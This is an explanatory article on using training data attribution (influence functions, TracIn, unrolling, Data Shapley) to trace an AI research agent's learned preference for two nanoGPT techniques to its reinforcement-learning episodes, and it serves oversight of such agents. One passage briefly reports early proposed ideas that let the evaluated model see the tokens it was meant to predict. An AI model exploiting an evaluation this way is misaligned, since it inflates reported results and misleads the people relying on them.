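# Tracing an AI research agent's preferences to its own experiments with training data attribution

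## What kind of agent learns a research preference from its own experiments?

An AI research agent is a language model that proposes machine learning experiments, runs them itself or through other software, and works from the results. Developers can also train the agent on these results, making it more likely to propose experiments like the successful ones. This training can give the agent a strong tendency to propose some kinds of experiment and avoid others. Someone overseeing an agent that keeps returning to one line of work would want to know which experiments led to this. Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples produced a given behaviour in a trained model. Researchers developed most of these methods on models that learn from a fixed collection of text or images. A research agent that learns from its own experiments generates its training examples as it goes,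 so it is far from obvious that the same methods can identify the experiments behind its tendencies.

### The training loop

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes in small steps. At each step, the training software takes a quantity to increase, such as the probability of a certain response, and computes its gradient. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the quantity would rise if that weight went up slightly. The software then moves all the weights slightly in the direction of the gradient. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, so comparing two checkpoints is the basic way to see what the training between them changed.

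In reinforcement learning, the size and direction of each push depend on a reward, a number that scores what the model did. For a research agent, the unit of experience is an episode: one proposal, the experiment run on it and the reward it earned. (Papers on reinforcement learning usually call this a rollout.)

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind at Stanford in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. It makes a good running example because the resulting preference is so easy to see. The agent was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, and its task was to improve nanoGPT, a small public codebase for training a 124-million-parameter language model. In every episode, the agent received the same prompt, which contained the baseline code and a request for ideas. It wrote its reasoning and then an idea in ordinary English. Another language model turned the idea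 into code changes, drafting ten versions in parallel and revising the ones that did not fit the codebase. A scheduler found free processors, and a worker trained the modified nanoGPT for a fixed 25 minutes.

The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the small model predicts text it has not trained on, so a lower loss earned a higher reward. An idea whose experiment failed to run earned 0. During early development, several ideas had changed the attention mechanism in a way that let the model see the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues therefore froze the evaluation settings and made the small model predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

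The loop trained only the agent that proposed the ideas, not the model that wrote the code. Most of the agent's own weights probably didn't change either, because Si and colleagues trained it through Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines describes as offering low-rank adaptation and no full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so whatever the agent learned from its experiments should be in the added weights.

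### One GRPO update

The training algorithm was GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. One update goes like this:

1. Sample a group. The model answers the same prompt many times. Si and colleagues drew 128 proposals per group on nanoGPT, and with eight GPUs per experiment that meant 1,024 GPUs running in parallel.
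2. Score it. Each experiment returns a reward, $r_1, \dots, r_{128}$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each one, so that above-average proposals come out positive and below-average ones negative.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the advantage of each episode:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

5. Change the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less so, each in proportion to $A_i$.

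In the last step, the software computes the gradient of each response's log-probability, multiplies it by the response's advantage, and averages the results over the group. It also limits how far one batch can push a response's probability. GRPO takes this limit from an older algorithm, PPO, and *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) writes out the PPO version. The limit uses the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not increase the objective.

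The unmodified nanoGPT code reaches a loss of 3.255, which is a reward of about 0.307. The best idea Si and colleagues found came from a separate search with Claude-4.5-Opus and reached a loss of 3.1407, or a reward of about 0.318. Suppose that in a group of four proposals, one matches that record, two do no better than the baseline, and one crashes. The rewards are 0.318, 0.307, 0.307 and 0, with a mean of 0.233 and a standard deviation of about 0.135. The advantages are roughly 0.63, 0.55, 0.55 and −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the record-matching idea only slightly more than an idea that changes nothing, and its strongest effect is to discourage the proposal that crashed.

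Because the advantage is relative, an episode's effect on the weights depends on the other episodes in its group. The same proposal with the same reward is reinforced in a weak group and discouraged in a strong one. If every response in a group is identical, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the advantage is zero and there is no learning signal. If no experiment crashes and the rewards differ only in the third decimal place, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it in step 4 scales those differences up to the same scale as larger ones, even if they are mostly noise from one run to the next.

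The update also covers the whole response. Si and colleagues passed only the finished idea to the code-writing model, but the training step changed the probability of the reasoning before it too, because that reasoning was part of the sampled response.

*AceGRPO* (2026) uses a similar training loop but spreads it over many problems. It trains another Qwen3-30B model with a variant of the algorithm on 134 machine learning competition tasks, with eight attempts per task and 64 attempts per step. Over 400 steps, that comes to 25,600 episodes, whereas Si and colleagues used a single prompt throughout. Some agents learn from another model's experiments instead of their own. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a student model learns to imitate the recorded work of GPT-5, so if the student came to favour some kind of experiment, the place to look for the cause would be GPT-5's choices.

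### What a research preference is

An agent can write far more candidate experiments than it has computing time to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) use the term research preference for how the agent divides a fixed budget of computing time among the candidates, including which directions it drops. Slightly more generally, a research preference is an agent's tendency to choose one kind of experiment or research direction over another before knowing the outcome.

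Foster and colleagues also built a test of it from old runs by AIRA-dojo, a research agent that searches through a tree of solutions by repeatedly taking a promising program, generating modified versions and running them. The runs covered 40 machine learning tasks on images, video and audio. From these trees they extracted 1,000 pairs of siblings, meaning competing solutions with the same parent, along with their plans, code and search history. They excluded near-ties. The right answer in each pair is the solution with the higher best score on the test data, counting its own score and those of its descendants. A candidate that starts badly can therefore still be the right answer if it can be fixed or extended. Foster and colleagues concede that this method favors candidates that scored well early, because the original search spent more effort on them, which gave them more descendants and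 more chances at a high score.

Guessing scores 50% on this test. Three frontier models that judged from the written material alone scored between 64.66% and 67.44%. An agent that could first run small pilot experiments scored 78.52% with five minutes for the pilots and 84.02% with four hours. All these models had frozen weights, so no experiment changed them. They used what they already knew and what was in their context. Foster and colleagues therefore provide a definition and a test set, but an example of learning has to come from other work.

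Their test also scores preferences as right or wrong, but a strong preference need not be a good one. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models propose and rank small experiments inspired by recent papers, then had a separate model attempt all 415 proposals. An agent's top choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment that a panel of model auditors valued most, but Kanke could not show that it beat the agent's first proposal. The agents still had strong habits. For one paper, on faster text generation, four models, each working both alone and as a team, all began their proposals with the same check of the same correctness argument. Tracing a preference to its origins means explaining habits like this, whether or not they are wise.

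### From 51 proposals to 119

In the nanoGPT run, Si and colleagues read through the proposals and noticed that two ideas kept recurring. One was to replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm, another standard way of rescaling the signals inside a network. The other was to keep an exponential moving average of checkpoints, so that the model being evaluated is a blend of recent versions of itself. Each epoch is a group of 128 proposals. The two ideas accounted for 51 of them (40%) at epoch 0, before any training, and 119 (93%) at epoch 68. That increase is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

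Training raised the average reward on nanoGPT, the usual measure of success, from 0.194 to 0.246, though fewer crashes alone could have produced that increase because failures counted as 0. The maximum reward in each epoch fluctuated with no clear upward trend. On a second task, improving a method for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs, but the best result did not rise. Si and colleagues regard the maximum as the measure that matters for research, since one breakthrough is worth more than a hundred safe ideas. On that view, the agent learned to be reliable and stopped exploring.

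The agent's reasoning also got shorter rapidly on both tasks, while its ideas stayed about as long as before. To find out why, Si and colleagues sorted the proposals from the first 20 epochs by length of reasoning and compared the longest 30% with the shortest 30%. The proposals with long reasoning ran successfully less often. They hypothesise that longer reasoning goes with more complicated ideas, which are harder to implement, so training for reward favoured thinking less. The evidence is a correlation, but it fits the toy group above, where a crash was by far the worst outcome. When they also rewarded the agent for longer reasoning on the mathematics task, its reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose.

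The experiments in the run can't have caused the initial 40%, because none had happened yet. It came from whatever Qwen3-30B had learned before the run. The episodes can account for at most the change from 40% to 93%, and an attribution that doesn't separate this change from the starting 40% will credit experiments with a preference the agent already had.

There is a plausible account of how a head start grows. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a model to propose technical improvements and sorted its ideas into families of methods. Their initial model already favoured certain families, and GRPO amplified this. Measures of how varied the families were moved by 18–29%, while measures of how varied the wording was moved by only 2–8%, so a reader going by the wording could easily have missed it. Their analysis splits the reward of an idea into the average for its family, $\mu_c$,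 and the idea's own deviation from that average, $\delta q$. In a group whose rewards have standard deviation $s$, the advantage before any correction is then

$$A_i = \frac{\delta q_i - \overline{\delta q}}{s} + \frac{\mu_{c_i} - \overline{\mu}}{s}$$

where the bars stand for averages over the group. The second term is the same for every member of a family. A mediocre idea from a family that usually does well can come out positive on the strength of it, the family becomes more common in the next group, and more of its members collect the bonus.

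Noisy scores and lopsided training data probably don't explain the concentration. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced their data across families, it stayed much the same. When they made the scoring more accurate, it got worse, with the leading family's share rising from 49.1% to 58.8% to 62.5% as the scorer improved. Unlike the agent in the nanoGPT run, theirs was not learning from its own experiments. Its rewards came from a model trained to predict the value of an idea from the history of software repositories. But the mechanism needs only a group-relative reward and families with unequal averages. The nanoGPT loop used a group-relative reward by design, and its families very likely had unequal averages.

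### Weights or prompt

An agent can also pick up a preference without any training. Si and colleagues ran a second, evolutionary kind of search in which the weights never change. After each round, the software pastes earlier ideas and their results into the prompt and asks for variations on the good ones and for some entirely new ones. On the mathematics task, Claude-4.5-Sonnet discovered that a plainer algorithm beat standard GRPO, and it built on that finding in every later round. This is in a sense a learned research preference, but the lesson is stored in the prompt, where anyone can read it or remove it by deleting the text.

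*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a set of tests for long-running research agents, describes a direct way to separate the two. The test stops an agent partway through a task and wipes its context, its notes and even the comments in its code, keeping only the current solution. The wiped agent's next change can then be compared with the next change from an agent with its memory intact. A habit that survives the wipe does not depend on those records. Some systems keep experience in both places. Tian and Yang, for example, update the weights of a small model on the scripts it has run and also show it earlier scripts to improve on.

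In the main nanoGPT run, the prompt was the same at epoch 68 as at epoch 0. Si and colleagues did try adding past results to the prompt during training, but that was a side experiment on the mathematics task, and they stopped it early for lack of clear gains. The extra 53 percentage points in the main run must therefore come from changes to the weights. Only the episodes caused those changes, and nobody can simply read the preference off the weights.

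The agent went through 68 groups of 128 episodes, or about 8,700 in total, between the two counts. The share could have risen from 40% to 93% because of a few dozen early experiments in which LayerNorm or checkpoint averaging happened to do well, or because of thousands of episodes that each had a small effect. Some of the responsible episodes may not mention either idea, since every crash that made a rival proposal less likely left more probability for these two. To tell which explanation is right, one first has to express the preference as a number computed from the model, such as the probability it gives to proposing LayerNorm, and then ask how that number would have differed without a particular episode.

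## How does training data attribution assign credit to a training example?

The most direct way to measure how much a training example mattered is to train the model again without it. Call the number that expresses the behaviour the target function, $f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights after training on everything and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the weights after training on everything except example $i$. The leave-one-out effect of that example is then

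$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

A negative value means that the target falls when the example goes, so the example was supporting the behaviour.

### Training again without one example

Leave-one-out retraining provides the reference answer because it requires no theory of how training works. *MAGIC* (2025) describes attribution as predicting a measurement on the trained model from the choice of training data, with the rest of the training setup held fixed. In leave-one-out, we retrain the model without the example and take that measurement directly, which gives the result the prediction should match.

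The trouble is the cost. Leave-one-out needs one extra training run per example. For the nanoGPT agent of Si and colleagues, that means about 8,700 more runs, even if every run reused the recorded rewards and repeated no experiments. (An agent with different weights would also have proposed different experiments later on, which leave-one-out on a fixed dataset ignores.)

One run per example is also too few. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and reshuffling them can change the model more than removing one does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) demonstrates this with a small network trained on a public dataset about concrete. The network's outputs varied a lot from run to run but hardly at all with which example was removed, so predicted and measured effects were almost uncorrelated. The effect of removing an example only showed up after averaging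 over many random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore uses the expected leave-one-out effect, an average over seeds, as the ground truth. This is what clinical trials call an average treatment effect, where the treatment is removing the example.

*LoRIF* (2026) measured leave-one-out effects for just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a language model about the size of the one in the nanoGPT task. For each of 50 seeds, this took one run on the full data and 50 runs that each left out one example, or 2,550 runs in total. Within a seed, all the runs shared their starting weights and data order, which removes some noise. At 50 runs per example, 8,700 episodes would take about 435,000 runs.

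### The influence function

An influence function estimates, without retraining, the effect of removing a training example. It does this by calculating how the result of training would shift if the example's weight changed slightly. Statisticians developed the idea for small models in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

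Training minimizes a loss, a number that is large when the model fits its examples badly. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ for a model with weights $\theta$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the sum of these losses over all examples plus any penalty on the size of the weights. The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of $J$.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\hat\theta) = 0$.
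2. Now give example $i$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$. Training minimizes $J(\theta) + \epsilon L_i(\theta)$ instead, and its new minimum $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ satisfies

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L_i(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to zero:

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L_i(\hat\theta) = 0$$

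Here $H$ is the Hessian of $J$, a table of second derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one weight changes.

4. Solve for the movement of the minimum:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$$

5. The target function depends on $\epsilon$ only through the weights, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$$

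This is the influence of example $i$ on the target: minus the target's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient.

The influence formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example's negative gradient is the direction in which the example pulls the weights. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero and no pull. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the weights. The same pull moves the weights less in directions where the total loss curves steeply, because of what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. The target's gradient measures how much that change in the weights affects the behaviour of interest. Even an example with a strong pull has no influence on the target if it moves the weights in a direction the target doesn't depend on.

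Koh and Liang checked whether all these parts are necessary by training a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a given test 7, although many of them actually hurt. When they left out the part of the gradient that reflects how badly the model fits each example, many images with almost no influence looked important.

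Koh and Liang also used the formula to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who were not readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children, and the model then misjudged many children in the test data. The model's coefficients did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when they picked one misjudged child and ranked the training patients by influence, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list.

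### Which way the sign points

The derivative above is for adding weight. Removing the example takes away its full weight of 1, so $\epsilon = -1$ and the two minus signs cancel:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang use the average loss over $n$ examples, so for them removal means $\epsilon = -1/n$, but the result is the same.

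The signs of influence scores are often confusing because papers differ in both the intervention and the target. Koh and Liang usually measure influence on the loss for a test example, which falls when the model improves, so a helpful example gets a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips the sign, so a positive score means the model would become less confident without the example. It is safest to state the intervention along with the number, as in "removing this episode would lower the log-odds by 0.32".

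### Four episodes

A model with a single weight is enough to see the formula at work, and where it goes wrong. Say that four episodes tested a technique and reported gains of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The model's weight $\theta$ is its estimate of the gain. Training minimizes half the squared errors plus half the square of the estimate, a penalty that pulls it towards zero:

$$J(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\theta-2)^2 + (\theta-1)^2 + \theta^2 + (\theta+1)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

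Setting the derivative to zero gives $5\theta - 2 = 0$, so the estimate is 0.4. Without the first episode, the equation becomes $4\theta = 0$ and the estimate is 0. The leave-one-out effect of the first episode is therefore −0.40.

To apply the influence function, we use the estimate itself as the target, so the target's gradient is 1. The first episode's gradient at the optimum is $0.4 - 2 = -1.6$. The Hessian is 5, because each of the four episodes contributes 1 and the penalty contributes 1. The formula predicts a change of $-1.6/5 = -0.32$, which has the right sign but is a fifth too small.

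| Reported gain | Estimate without this episode | Actual change | Influence function's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| −1 | 0.75 | +0.35 | +0.28 |

The shortfall arises because the formula divides by the Hessian, or curvature, computed with all four episodes. Removing one episode lowers the curvature from 5 to 4, and $-1.6/4$ is exactly −0.40. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, write the removal formula with the Hessian of the remaining data and note that the full Hessian is a reasonable substitute when the removed share is small. Here the removed share is a quarter, which is too large for that substitution to be accurate. With $n$ episodes and the same penalty, the predicted change is $n/(n+1)$ times the true change, so with 8,700 episodes the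 error would be about a hundredth of a percent.

All four predictions are too small by the same factor, so their ranking is still right. The factor is the same because every loss in this example is a parabola and every episode adds the same curvature. In a neural network, the curvature differs between examples and changes as the weights move, so the ranking can be wrong as well as the sizes. The technique showed no effect in the zero-gain episode, but that episode was holding the estimate down, so removing it raises the estimate.

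### TracIn

The first step of the derivation doesn't apply to an agent that learns by reinforcement learning. In the nanoGPT run, each epoch brought new proposals with their own advantages, so the weights never had a fixed total loss to minimize. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which needs no optimum because it follows the training run. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn treats the training set as fixed and considers how the weights change during training.

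The derivation starts with a single step. If training uses example $i$ at step $t$, with a step size $\eta_t$, the weights change by

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta_t \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

For a small step, the change in the target is approximately its gradient times the change in the weights:

$$f(\theta_{t+1}) - f(\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t \nabla f(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

Adding this up over all the steps that used example $i$ gives its TracIn score. When training uses batches of size $b$, each example in the batch gets its own term, divided by $b$. Garima and colleagues take the loss on a test example as the target and count a reduction as positive, which removes the minus sign. A positive product of the two gradients then means that the update lowers the test loss (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives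 the formula for any target function, including the log-probability of a particular action.

For a GRPO update, the loss on an episode is minus its advantage times the log-probability of the agent's response. Leaving aside the limit on how far a probability can move, episode $i$ in a group of $G$ therefore changes the target by about

$$\frac{\eta}{G} A_i \, \nabla f(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_i)$$

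where $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the probability of the response $o_i$. Two kinds of episode can raise the target. One has a positive advantage and a response whose gradient points the same way as the target's. The other has a negative advantage and a gradient that points the opposite way, as when a rival proposal crashes.

In the idealized version of TracIn, which assumes one example per training step and uses exact changes instead of approximate ones, the scores of all the examples add up to the total change in the target between the start and end of training. This suits the nanoGPT case well, since only the increase from 40% to 93% needs explaining.

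Recomputing gradients at every step of a long run is impractical, so Garima and colleagues use a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that this can reduce accuracy. On a small image model, Garima and colleagues found that many of the mislabelled images ranked highest at the 30th checkpoint were of deer and frogs, while trucks appeared at the 150th. They explain this by the model learning different classes at different times. Using checkpoints has a further drawback for a research agent, because the method scores every example at every checkpoint, as if training had used the example at each one. This is roughly true when training passes over a fixed dataset many times. But an episode from epoch 3 normally enters training only at epoch 3, so the checkpoint from epoch 60 is the wrong place to measure how it changed the model.

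### The push and what is left of it

TracIn records how far an example moved the target when training used it. This isn't the same as how different the final model would have been without it. To see the gap, train the one-weight model step by step instead of solving for its minimum. Start at 0, leave out the penalty, and use each of the four episodes once, in the order 2, 1, 0, −1, with a step size of 0.2. Each step moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the gain that the episode reported:

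$$0 \to 0.40 \to 0.52 \to 0.416 \to 0.133$$

The episodes' TracIn scores are 0.40, 0.12, −0.10 and −0.28, and they add up to the final estimate of 0.13. Rerunning the training without the first episode gives a final estimate of −0.072. Removing that episode therefore lowers the estimate by 0.205, only about half of its TracIn score of 0.40. The two numbers differ because each later step closes a fifth of the gap between the estimate and that step's target, which shrinks any earlier shift to 80% of its size. After three such steps, the first episode's shift of 0.40 has shrunk to $0.40 \times 0.8^3 = 0.205$.

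A TracIn score also depends on the order of the training examples. If the same episodes arrive in reverse, the zero-gain episode scores +0.04 instead of −0.10, because the estimate is below zero when that episode arrives. An influence function gives the same score for either order, because it uses only the final weights, and the minimum of a fixed loss doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

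Unrolled differentiation does keep track of the decay. It treats the whole sequence of updates as one calculation and differentiates the final model weights with respect to the weight given to one example. In the toy run, it gives exactly the 0.205. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that this approach does not require training to have converged and can account for the optimizer, the step sizes and when an example appeared. But it needs every intermediate state of the training run, which is far too much to store for a large model. Their method, Source, divides the run into segments, treats gradients and curvature as constant within each one, and needed six checkpoints in their experiments.

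Bae and colleagues pay particular attention to models trained in several stages. If a model learns from one dataset and then another, an influence function computed on the two together assumes that the final weights are optimal for both, although the model may have forgotten part of the first. A research agent is such a model, since Qwen3-30B had been through its original training before it proposed any experiments.

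These methods estimate three different effects of an episode. Influence functions estimate how the optimum would move if the episode had less weight. TracIn estimates how far the episode pushed the target when training used it. Unrolling estimates how this particular run would have ended if the episode had had less weight. Finding out whether the final preference depends on an episode requires unrolling or retraining, while TracIn is a better fit for tracing how the preference formed.

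### Copies and Data Shapley

Leave-one-out can underestimate the importance of examples that overlap, and more computing power would not fix this. If the training data contains two copies of an example, removing one usually changes little, because the other still teaches the model the same thing. Garima and colleagues point out that both copies then look unimportant even if together they mattered a great deal. *Integrated Influence* (2025) notes that when examples partly overlap, removing one takes away only the information unique to it. Overlap is normal among the 128 proposals, where the same idea appears dozens of times.

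Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, borrowed a solution from game theory. Their Data Shapley value measures what an example adds to training sets of every possible size and composition, not only to the complete one. Take every subset $S$ of the other examples, train with and without example $i$, and average the differences:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

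Here $V(S)$ is the measurement on a model trained on $S$, and the denominator counts the subsets of the same size as $S$, so that each size gets equal weight. Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant, this is the only formula that meets three conditions: an example that never changes the result gets zero credit, two examples that always contribute equally get equal credit, and if the measurement is the sum of two others, an example's credit is the sum of its credits for those two. If two identical episodes are each enough to teach the agent a habit, leave-one-out gives both zero credit, whereas Data Shapley gives each of them half.

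In the four-episode example, when the measurement is the estimate, the Shapley values are 0.64, 0.28, −0.08 and −0.44, which add up to the whole estimate of 0.4. If we reverse the signs of the leave-one-out effects so that support counts as positive, they add up to only 0.10.

The formula's drawback is the number of subsets. Four episodes have 16, and each additional episode doubles the number. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the average by adding examples in random orders and stopping once further additions hardly change the result, but this still requires training many models. They also stress that an example has no universal value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the other data and the measurement.

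### Turning a research preference into a number

The choice of measurement runs through all of these methods, and none of them makes it for the user. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) says plainly that the target function "is left to the user". For a research preference, one natural choice is the log-odds of proposing one kind of idea over another. Over the nanoGPT run, the log-odds of LayerNorm or checkpoint averaging against all other proposals went from

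$$\ln\frac{51}{77} = -0.41 \quad \text{to} \quad \ln\frac{119}{9} = 2.58$$

This is a rise of 2.99, which means that the odds became about 20 times as high.

With several prompts, the target is the average over them. If $A$ is the favoured kind of idea, $B$ the alternative and $X$ the set of prompts, then

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \left[ \log P_\theta(A \mid x) - \log P_\theta(B \mid x) \right]$$

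Gradient-based methods need a target that changes smoothly with the weights, which a count of proposals does not. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, faced the same problem when they traced grammatical preferences to training sentences. They had pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were grammatical. The usual score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, but a tiny change in the weights either leaves this share unchanged or makes it jump. They instead took a smooth function of the difference between the two log-probabilities and averaged it over hundreds of pairs for each grammatical phenomenon. They tested the effect of removing training sentences on separate pairs that they hadn't used to select those sentences. A test of a research preference also needs separate examples for this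 step.

The agent can propose LayerNorm in countless ways, and $P_\theta(A \mid x)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Nobody can list them all, but a sample is enough to estimate the gradient. By the rules for differentiating a logarithm, the gradient of $\log P_\theta(A \mid x)$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the responses that belong to $A$. So one can draw proposals from the model, sort them into $A$ and $B$, average the gradients within each group, and subtract one average from the other.

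Computing the target from probabilities also matters for precision, because counting would be too noisy to detect the effect of a single episode. The final figure of 2.58 depends on nine proposals and has a standard error of about 0.35. If the total rise of 2.99 were spread evenly over 8,700 episodes, each would account for 0.0003, about a thousandth of that error.

### Which alternatives

The log-odds of −0.41 and 2.58 compare the two ideas with everything else the agent proposed. Suppose, for illustration, that the 77 other proposals at the start were 60 ambitious ideas that often crashed and 17 modest, reliable ones, and that only one ambitious idea and eight modest ones remained at the end. The log-odds of the two ideas would have risen by 4.94 against the ambitious ideas but by only 1.60 against the modest ones.

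The choice of alternative also affects which episodes get credit, and it partly determines in advance whether failures can count as a cause. In the simplest case, when an ambitious proposal crashes, the other ideas gain the probability it loses in proportion to what each already had, so the odds between LayerNorm and a modest rival don't change. The crash then has a large influence if the target compares LayerNorm with ambitious ideas, and none if it compares LayerNorm with modest ones. In a real network the gradients overlap, so the separation is less clean, but the direction of the effect should be similar.

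An analyst also has to choose whether to count LayerNorm and checkpoint averaging together on the favoured side of the comparison, as Si and colleagues did. If training made one more common at the expense of the other, an episode could support the pair but count against one of the two techniques.

### Which prompts

The figure of 2.58 describes what the agent proposes on one prompt, for one codebase. That target is right for explaining why this run converged. To study whether the agent would push the same ideas on an unrelated project, the target has to include prompts from other projects. The episodes that made the habit general may not be the ones that made it strong on the original prompt. Building the target in a context where the preference doesn't appear can make the attribution misleading.

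Using a single prompt has another drawback. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that attribution from one query tends to return training examples that share its surface features. In one case, a model fine-tuned on partly malicious data gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, along with irrelevant remarks about identity verification and privacy. The training examples that an ordinary influence function ranked highest were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. For a research agent, the equivalent would be a list of episodes that happen to mention the same variable names as the prompt. Averaging over many prompts should reduce the effect of such coincidences, since the variable names change from prompt to prompt but the preference doesn't.

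But the average change in log-odds can also hide how rarely the agent proposes the favoured idea. A prompt on which the idea goes from one proposal in 1,000 to one in 100 adds 2.3 to the sum, while a prompt on which it goes from 40% to 60% adds 0.8. The first prompt counts for more, although the agent still almost never proposes the idea there. Averaging the changes in probability would give the second prompt more weight.

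### Proposals or judgments

One can also show the agent two written ideas and ask which it would rather run. The target is then the log-probability of answering "the first" minus that of answering "the second", preferably averaged over both orders in case the model favours one position. This takes much less compute, because the answer can be a single token and there are no families of responses to sort. Many suitable pairs already exist. Foster and colleagues built 1,000 from old research runs, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) offers 11,488 drawn from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

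The way an agent proposes experiments can differ from the way it judges them. Kanke measured the two separately for this reason, and the larger models in that study were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at ranking them. In the nanoGPT run, training only changed the probability of whole responses, and the agent never had to compare two ideas. A judgment target would measure whether the habit of proposing LayerNorm had also led to a stated preference for it. The episodes with the most influence on that preference could be quite different from those with the most influence on proposals, and if the habit had not affected the preference, the scores would be mostly noise.

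A target based on the agent's proposals can include the reasoning before each idea or leave it out. If we hold the reasoning fixed and score only the idea that follows, an episode gets no credit for teaching the agent to reason towards simple changes.

### A technique or a broad leaning

Si and colleagues say that the agent converged on a few ideas that are simple to implement, which is a broader preference than one for two particular techniques. To use "simple ideas" as a target for attribution, a person or model has to label proposals as simple or complicated. Other broad preferences can be labeled in the same way. For example, Kanke had three model reviewers label each experiment by its relation to the paper that inspired it. Pooled over seven papers, 33 of the 65 experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 proposed checked a claim in the paper (log-odds 0.03), compared with 8 of 69 for GPT-6.1 Sol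 (log-odds −2.03), though both models were given the same instructions.

*Concept-TRAK* (2025) offers a precedent for tracing something this general in image generators. It defines its target as the expected presence of a concept across the images a model generates, rather than in a single image. Kowal and colleagues instead find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with a trait, such as malice, and use the strength of the activation along that direction as the target. For the violent answer about revenge, this method retrieved training data about conspiracy theories and criminality instead of tax relief and cooking. The method depends on the direction actually representing the trait.

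Their comparison also measures how much the choice of target matters. They computed influence scores twice with the same training data, model and formula, once with the model's loss on particular answers as the target and once with the activation along the trait's direction. For most of the four datasets they tested, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45.

A broader target can reverse the sign of an episode's influence. For example, an agent might propose LayerNorm or checkpoint averaging 40% of the time, a small change to the learning rate 20% of the time, and complicated ideas 40% of the time. An episode in which the learning-rate change did well then raises the odds of that proposal by about a tenth relative to the others. This lowers the log-odds of LayerNorm or checkpoint averaging against everything else by 0.034, so the episode counts against the preference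 if that is the target. If the target is instead the log-odds of simple ideas against complicated ones, the episode raises it by the same amount and counts in favour.

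## Can the methods be run on models and episodes of realistic size?

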